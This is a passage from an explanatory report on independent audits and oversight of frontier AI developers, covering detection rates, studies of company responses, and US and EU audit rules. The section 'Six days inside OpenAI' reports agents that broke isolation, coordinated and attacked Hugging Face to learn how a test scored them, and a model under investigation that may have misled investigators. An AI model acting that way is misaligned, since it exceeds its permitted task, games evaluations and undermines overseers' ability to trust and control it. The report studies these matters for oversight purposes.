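
The 0.4 is the chance that the auditor misses a fault, and the 0.9 is the chance that a sound system gets a clean report. The audit has lowered the chance of a fault from 50% to 31%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. Changing the assumptions gives different answers:

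| Situation | Chance of a serious fault after the clean report |
|---|---|
| The example above | 31% |
| The reader began at 10% instead of 50% | 5% |
| A second, fully independent auditor also finds nothing | 16% |
| A second auditor with identical blind spots also finds nothing | 31% |
| The auditor catches only 30% of real faults | 44% |

A clean report is good evidence that a system doesn't have many faults, but weak evidence that it has none. If an auditor has an independent 60% chance of catching each fault, the chance of missing a single fault is 40%. If there are four, the chance of missing them all is 0.4⁴, or about 3%.

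The 60% is an estimate. If it came from 12 catches in 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%, which would put the 31% in the example between about 20% and 40%.

Few people who commission reviews of AI developers could do this calculation, because they don't know their reviewers' detection rates. An organiser could measure these rates without much difficulty by making several altered copies of an old risk report. The organiser might count a missing survey answer as a reassuring one in the first copy and delete a failed test from the second. Reviewers would receive a mixture of altered and untouched copies without knowing which was which, and would have the same time and access as in a real review. The untouched copies would reveal any reviewer who objected to everything.

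For judgments with no agreed answer, the organiser could send a random tenth of cases to a second panel that doesn't know about the first. Doing this at NeurIPS added about 10% to the reviewing work. A different team could also repeat a random sample of finished audits without warning, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

The organiser should then publish the detection and false-alarm rates for each kind of fault, because an overall rate can hide weaknesses. Skepthical's overall detection rate in astrophysics was 71%, but it missed more than half of the false citations. A panel might similarly be excellent at checking statistics and poor at noticing a threat that the developer left out.

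Planted faults may still be easier to find than real ones. The models caught nearly everything in Litvak's first set, so he had to make the errors subtler. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed more gradually. Organisers can reduce the problem by copying faults that earlier reviews missed but someone later found, such as the missing survey answer, although this leaves out faults that nobody has found.

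## What happened after rules and findings were published

Finding faults reduces risk only if somebody acts on the findings. To see whether this happens, researchers have searched the public record for fixes to reported problems, evidence that companies kept their promises, and audits required by law. Unlike the experiments, these studies examined real conduct, but the researchers could mostly see only what companies chose to disclose.

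### Findings without a public response

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI companies act on the risks that outsiders find. They extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

They kept a finding if it was empirical and adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. They then applied preset criteria for significant risk. For each remaining finding, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response. To count, the response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly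 attributed to the finding.

| Group of findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of the 211 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 | 86% of the 179 |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of the 211 |
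| Adverse findings that led to binding policy action | 1 | 0.5% of the 211 |

A company that gave no public response may still have acted on a finding. It may have fixed the problem quietly to avoid showing attackers where to look, or announced a fix without crediting the outsider who found it. FAR.AI, for example, sent its jailbreaks to frontier companies before publication. A company that used them to retrain a filter but never mentioned FAR.AI would count as unresponsive. The most recent findings date from August 2026, so companies had only about three months to respond to them before the study appeared on 18 November.

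Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) had a response that met the definition. That figure is consistent with companies acting on 14% of findings and always giving credit, or acting on 56% and giving credit a quarter of the time.

The attribution rule is strict, but a looser one would have left the researchers guessing which changes were connected to which findings, because developers change their models so often that some change follows almost any finding. Even an explicit credit isn't conclusive, because a company can thank an evaluator for a fix it had already planned. An announcement also doesn't establish that the fix worked.

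The study has stronger evidence on what outsiders can verify. For 154 findings of significant risk, a customer or regulator relying on public documents could not confirm that the developer had dealt with the problem. Casper and colleagues also compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and suggest that formal procedures for responding to findings and following up would make AI companies act more consistently. This is plausible, but the study can't test it because its counts come from only one industry.

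### Promises to the White House

Promises should be easier to trace, because the company has said in advance what it will do. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as red-teaming, security and research on social risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

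Two researchers independently assigned each of the 480 scores and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. All four authors then discussed the rest. About half of the final scores were positive, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, which puts 75.6% roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as a promise to advance privacy.

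The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but that can't be right. No company scored above 66.7%, so the average can't exceed 21%.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, averaging 34%.

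These were the rarest indicators:

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | None |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic |
| Share information with the government | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Red-team all the listed kinds of risk | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Google, Inflection |

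The highest average score was 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full scores, but eight of those fourteen made no models that produce such material, which raised the average. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

A company could also score zero on a commitment it had kept, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies might have good reason to keep their security measures secret, but for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

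The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a constructive step even if it also did something that worked against that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments, so the gap does not show that signing earlier made companies behave better. The researchers' automated search also covered actions since the start of 2023, months before any company had signed, so some of the credited conduct may predate the commitments.

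The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, ran a similar check on the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part. Some of these companies were late or had met the commitments only in part, since Meta and xAI had both published frameworks by December 2025.

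### New York's law on hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and notify applicants that it uses the tool. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audit results and notices.

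The researchers got their list of employers mainly from a Cornell University careers office. The list covered companies that had hired recent communication or information science graduates, or at least two graduates of any kind. The researchers added the top 100 internship providers and the employers identified in a pilot study. After removing companies far from New York, they had 511 employers and randomly chose 391. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked the employers for corrections.

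They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Only 11 had both. These figures may be too high for employers of this kind, because the pilot had searched specifically for published audits and found 14 from employers. If all 14 were on the final list, the random sample would have included about 11 of them, more than half of the 18.

The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

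Nobody knew how many of the 391 employers had to publish an audit. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The 18 audits would mean 5% compliance if all 391 employers used covered tools, but 90% if only 20 did.

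Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer broke the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in its website, or have decided not to publish a completed audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs because of the law, an effect that a search for audits would miss.

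The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 50% of men and 35% of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation under federal discrimination law, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

Employers may have been publishing only favourable results. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. If 40 of 100 audited tools had a low ratio, and employers published all 60 good audits but only 4 of the bad ones, readers would see a pass rate of 94% when the true rate was 60%.

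Employers also have a financial incentive not to publish their audits. An employer that doesn't publish faces a theoretical maximum of about $547,500 a year in fines, while an unfavorable audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

More audits became public later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They searched for every public audit rather than sampling employers, so their total can't show whether the compliance rate rose.

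State auditors had access that the students lacked. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that officials handled complaints inconsistently, rarely enforced the law on their own initiative and reviewed employers' audits poorly. RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the state auditors found 17 potential ones.

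The city agreed to most of the recommendations, but that doesn't guarantee it will implement them. The same Comptroller made recommendations in 2023 on how city agencies use AI themselves, and a follow-up by his office found that the city had only partly implemented them by April 2026 (City & State, 2026). The city had set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but some assessments were voluntary, and it still relied on agencies to report which tools they used.

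### Six days inside OpenAI

Outsiders studying a developer rarely get the access a state auditor has. Three researchers came closer to it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

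They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators negotiated wording to mark the cuts and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they described. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report contained more than a hundred.

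About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test scored them. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to attack in the permitted way, which gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. Agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

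The repeat visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't tell what share of agents had stayed out of it. After they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some transcripts from the earlier set. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on that board.

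The investigators still couldn't read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although it was one of the models under investigation. It produced over a thousand pages, overlooked data and invented differences between datasets. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. They also found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the cases they saw were small tests and easy to spot.

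*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, cites the short visits and the reliance on AI as reasons to consider the study incomplete. The investigators disclosed both limits, and people could not have read that much material in six days without AI. Nobody outside the company examined how training had shaped the agents, which is a more serious gap. One researcher noted that agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another, but the question was out of scope.

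According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. Investigators could learn more by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changed.

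The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did over a few days in July, but not of whether OpenAI's later safeguards work, because the investigators didn't examine them.

### Accusations of broken promises

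Outsiders can show that a developer broke its own framework only if the rule was in force and clear enough to test. xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, which looks like a straightforward failure. But the model also exceeded cybersecurity thresholds that appeared only in a draft of xAI's framework, so the release did not breach an adopted limit. Other developers have rewritten their pledges to pause, which also makes later accusations harder to prove.

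On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones objected that the terms fell short of the pledge. For example, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and can choose which staff the evaluators may speak to. OpenAI answered by pointing to a different commitment.

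OpenAI promised "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data, in an announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it plausible that OpenAI is meeting the accord. He welcomes the assessments but notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge, which was much stronger. On the published terms, the critics are right about the pledge, but that doesn't amount to a breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is a separate document.

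California sued OpenAI in the same week. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. His accusations concern the company's conduct and culture rather than a specific clause in its framework. The case could still reveal evidence that voluntary reviewers never see, because a court can order a company to hand over records.

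### What would have happened anyway

Judging whether a rule or a published finding changed a company's behaviour requires some idea of what the company would have done without it. Researchers in Gujarat could estimate this because they assigned factories to the new audit rules at random. Nobody has done anything similar with AI developers.

Casper and colleagues' 14%, for example, doesn't show whether publication made developers more likely to fix problems, because there is no fix rate for comparable unpublished problems. Published findings could be compared with problems of similar severity that outsiders reported privately, but only the developers and evaluators have records of the private reports.

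The published findings are also a selected sample. Companies that cooperate with evaluators may have more of their faults exposed and be more willing to fix them. Other findings are never published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that some agreements let a developer withdraw from publication, so the public learns only that a review took place. The missing findings could bias the 14% in either direction, because developers might suppress problems they don't intend to fix, or might fix problems privately and see no reason to publicise them.

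In New York, Wright and colleagues couldn't tell whether discrimination had risen or fallen, because few employers published audits and those that did may have been the ones with good results. A better test would compare hiring outcomes at similar employers inside and outside the city, starting before the law took effect. Even then, a change might come from employers abandoning the software rather than making it fairer. Whether that left applicants better or worse off would depend on how people made the decisions instead.

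The White House commitments would be harder to test in this way, because most of the leading American developers signed within a few months of one another, and the companies that didn't sign differ in too many other ways to be a good comparison. Researchers could at least check whether each practice began before or after the company signed. That would rule out the promise as the cause of any earlier practice, though later ones might still have other causes, such as pressure from customers.

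New laws should produce better records. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's Senate Bill 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, by requiring developers to disclose their practices and letting public bodies check them. The disclosures would help outsiders distinguish a developer that did nothing from one that acted but didn't report it. They would be less useful for measuring the law's own effect, since many of the records will exist only because the law requires them, and there will be few earlier records to compare them with.

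## Who chooses, pays and informs the reviewers

OpenAI chose the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in and set the terms of their work. Most outside reviews of frontier developers have worked in roughly the same way. In 2026 the White House and several states took steps to make such reviews routine, but under nearly all the new rules the developer still chooses and pays the reviewer.

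### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of everything else the company runs. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines a well-protected public product and misses a riskier internal model.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
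- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in chat becomes part of an agent that works through long tasks.
- The public service is secure but the servers holding the model weights aren't, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. An audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered that model, so its findings could have been favourable and still correct.

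To tell readers how much an audit has covered, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level and duration | What the auditors see | What they take on trust | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | One system through its API, with filters on and off, its chain of thought, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | They found no evidence that this system has a particular dangerous ability |
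| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Key systems in more depth, samples of training and test logs, computing records, full safety cases, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own release procedure |
| AAL-3, high: several years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
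| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, and hardware and sites that they inspect without warning | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

The biggest practical difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 audit should catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but a company determined to deceive its auditors would probably succeed. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

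Some recent reviews would not reach AAL-1, the lowest level on this scale, which typically takes a few weeks. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic came closer to AAL-2, though it focused on a single question.

### Why the top two levels are out of reach

At AAL-3, auditors need to know about every large training run, including any the company hasn't mentioned. This requires a reliable account of how the company uses its computing hardware, preferably with cryptographic records that show how it trained each model. Such accounting is still technically difficult. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has been running, and auditors would destroy samples of it to check for tampering.

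Auditors also need secure environments where they can test a model without taking the company's secrets and without the company watching the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such environment, OpenMined's PySyft, but only on small, non-production systems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they marked both dates as uncertain.

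Two of the requirements for AAL-3 are that someone other than the audited company pays the auditors and that an oversight body receives the unredacted report. Legislators could arrange both without any new technology. Illinois, the only state that requires audits of frontier developers, lets developers pay their own auditors and does not explicitly entitle any state body to the full report, so even an excellent audit under its law would fall short of AAL-3.

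### What developers use outsiders for

Brundage and colleagues ask what the public needs in order to trust a company's claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, focuses instead on how outsiders can help with a company's own risk assessment, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions they can serve.

The first function is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's work. They may rerun its tests, review its methods or examine the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. For example, if a developer tests for biological weapons risk with questions about laboratory protocols, a reviewer could ask whether those questions cover the steps that actually hinder weapon-makers. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mostly of this kind. The second is robustness, in which outsiders test the same safety claim with their own methods,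 such as attacks on the safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which they lend the developer expertise or staff it lacks.

According to the Forum, outside assessments do not replace internal ones, and developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This flexibility is useful, since a model far below every threshold may need only a light check. But it also lets a company decide how closely outsiders look, even though a bad result would harm that company.

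Supplementation can conflict with later auditing. A firm that designs a developer's biology tests would be judging its own work if it then audited them, and California will prohibit registered auditors from doing this. The Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so each such contract may rule out one of the few potential auditors for that part of the developer's work.

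The Forum also points out that evaluations of frontier models have no agreed technical standards, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. That is a good reason to be as cautious about developers' own tests as about outside assessments.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

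President Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). The accord is legally voluntary, and the signatories agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies accepted some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

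| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is a month before their deadline for settling the standards that the auditors will presumably check. An auditor could use that month to help write better standards, but would then be assessing its own advice. The companies also set no deadline for finishing the audits, so the board committees may review compliance in January without any audit findings.

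Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep its word by commissioning a searching investigation, and another by paying for a narrow check from the firm that designed its controls. Schellman sells this kind of assessment and would probably benefit if accreditation became compulsory, which is a reason to look carefully at its preferred remedy, but the gap it identifies is real. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other organisations count as the external audit.

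Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report, he said in an interview quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as part of how to hold developers accountable. Those laws could help after a disaster, but it isn't clear that a company would break any of them by hiring a weak auditor.

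### What state and European rules require

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Neither law requires an audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. In principle, a company that hardly used outsiders could comply by saying so. In California, a developer can be fined for materially false statements about its compliance, but only the Attorney General can sue over such violations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

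Illinois Senate Bill 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The audit report must explain any material deviation from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

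According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), this audit covers compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, while Latham & Watkins describes it as covering the whole Act. In either case, the audit mainly tests whether a company keeps its commitments rather than whether they are adequate, so vague or modest commitments make it easier to pass.

Under Illinois law, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Such standards can help an auditor plan the work and document evidence, but not judge whether a test for biological weapons risk is hard enough, because nobody has agreed how hard it should be. The first audits may also have little conduct to examine, since the duties to follow a framework and to have an audit begin on the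 same day.

A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. It also roughly equals the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone would give a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Bad publicity and the larger penalties for repeat violations are stronger incentives.

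California regulates AI auditors without requiring audits. Under Assembly Bill 1405, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's controls comply with state law. Senate Bill 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations" that the state has judged to have expertise in AI risk. An audit that meets the state's standards may help a company in court, because it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

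The registration requirement was due to begin in 2029, but an executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom has brought the launch of both schemes forward to 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the order also asked experts to consider whether the state should require frontier developers to host one of these organisations permanently in their laboratories and have it verify their safety frameworks. The experts' recommendations were due by 16 November.

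Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exemption makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it also weakens developers' incentive to help new ones get started. The European Commission can carry out its own evaluations under the AI Act and appoint independent experts to do them.

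| Rule | Who chooses the outsider | Standard | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | None specified for auditors | A committee of the board | None |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The company, if it uses one | None specified for assessors | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
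| Illinois SB 315 | The company | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | The public and state officials get a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | The company | The auditor can lose its registration |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | The Code's criteria for evaluators and tests | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | None for breaking the Code itself, but fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

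For a company with $10 billion in turnover, a 3% penalty would be $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

### Payment and selection

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, as the trial in Gujarat showed. California and Illinois ban fees that depend on the result of an audit. These bans remove the most direct incentive, but an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract.

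An earlier draft of California's bill was stricter and barred a verification organisation from depending financially on the company it assessed. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), allows payment at market rates and has the state consider whether an organisation keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment, which is much harder for an outsider to check.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the higher levels to spread their income across clients, which is difficult with so few frontier developers. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord would still get an average of one sixth of its income from each. Large accounting and security firms have many other clients, but Latham & Watkins warns that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

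If developers paid auditors through a common fund, no developer could stop paying an auditor because it disliked a report. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and legislators could collect auditors' fees in the same way. A public body would have to set the fees and judge the quality of the work, which requires expertise that many governments lack.

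A company that can choose its auditor could look for the most lenient one, even if an independent fund pays for the audit. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 60% chance of finding a serious problem. A company that hires one of them has a 40% chance of a clean report. If it privately tries all three, the chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois requires audits. This is a sensible way to find and fix problems early, but it could also show a company which auditor to avoid. If companies had to disclose every audit they began, including trials and abandoned ones, readers could at least see that a company had changed auditors. Disclosure would be a small burden, though it might discourage some useful trials.

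Random assignment would stop companies from shopping for auditors, but a company would have to reveal its secrets to a firm it didn't choose, which might not have the right specialists. Rotating a few auditors among a few rivals would also increase the risk that one company's methods leak to another. A less drastic option is to take the choice away from management. Anthropic has done this in part by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve reviewers, and companies that signed the accord could give a similar role to their new board committees.

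### Access, secrecy and speed

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and an auditor with copies of internal documents is another target. Illinois therefore lets developers restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require auditors to read material on site. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team.

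These precautions can make it harder to check the auditors' own work. California will require registered auditors to keep the documentation supporting their results for at least ten years, while Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to retain material. An auditor working under both laws might have to ask the company to store the evidence, which would leave the company holding records that someone might later need to challenge its audit.

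A company can also refuse to show reviewers something. In financial auditing, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must say so and may decline to give a clean opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to also draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds access without adequate justification. California's rules come close to this by requiring an audit report to list material gaps in evidence and access. This requirement gives the company a reason to cooperate only if someone outside the company reads the report.

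The objection about speed is harder to answer. OpenAI released Astra two days after concluding that the model had reached the Critical threshold, whereas an AAL-2 audit takes months. A company that waited for a full audit of every model would fall behind its competitors, and the results might be out of date by the time they appeared.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and security culture once or twice a year, review major events such as releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor model behaviour and settings automatically. Each finding would lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer held. An auditor who already knew the company would have less to do before a release.

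This arrangement depends on standing access, and auditors who spend years in a laboratory may come to share its staff's view of which risks are acceptable. Newsom's proposal to place verifiers permanently on site would have the same problem. Changing auditors every few years would help, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

### The right to publish

In Illinois, the developer decides what to remove from the published audit report. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe its reasons as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted version. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. An investigation or lawsuit might still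 lead to its disclosure.

California's auditors deliver their reports to the company, and the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not require anyone to publish them. Developers can advertise favourable audits and keep quiet about bad ones. The public could then see a misleadingly good sample of audits, as may have happened with hiring software in New York.

One remedy is to send the full report to a regulator and have the auditor state publicly whether the redactions hide anything important. METR has made such statements about some of Anthropic's reports. The regulator would need secure systems and staff who could understand the report. Companies might also become more guarded with auditors if every answer could reach an official with the power to fine them, which matters because reviewers have learned a lot from voluntary answers. But if no official sees the full report, only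 the company can judge whether its redactions were fair.

### Staff who change sides

Frontier AI companies want to hire the same people who can audit them. An auditor who hopes for a job at a developer may judge it too leniently, and one who has just left a job there may be reviewing decisions made by friends.

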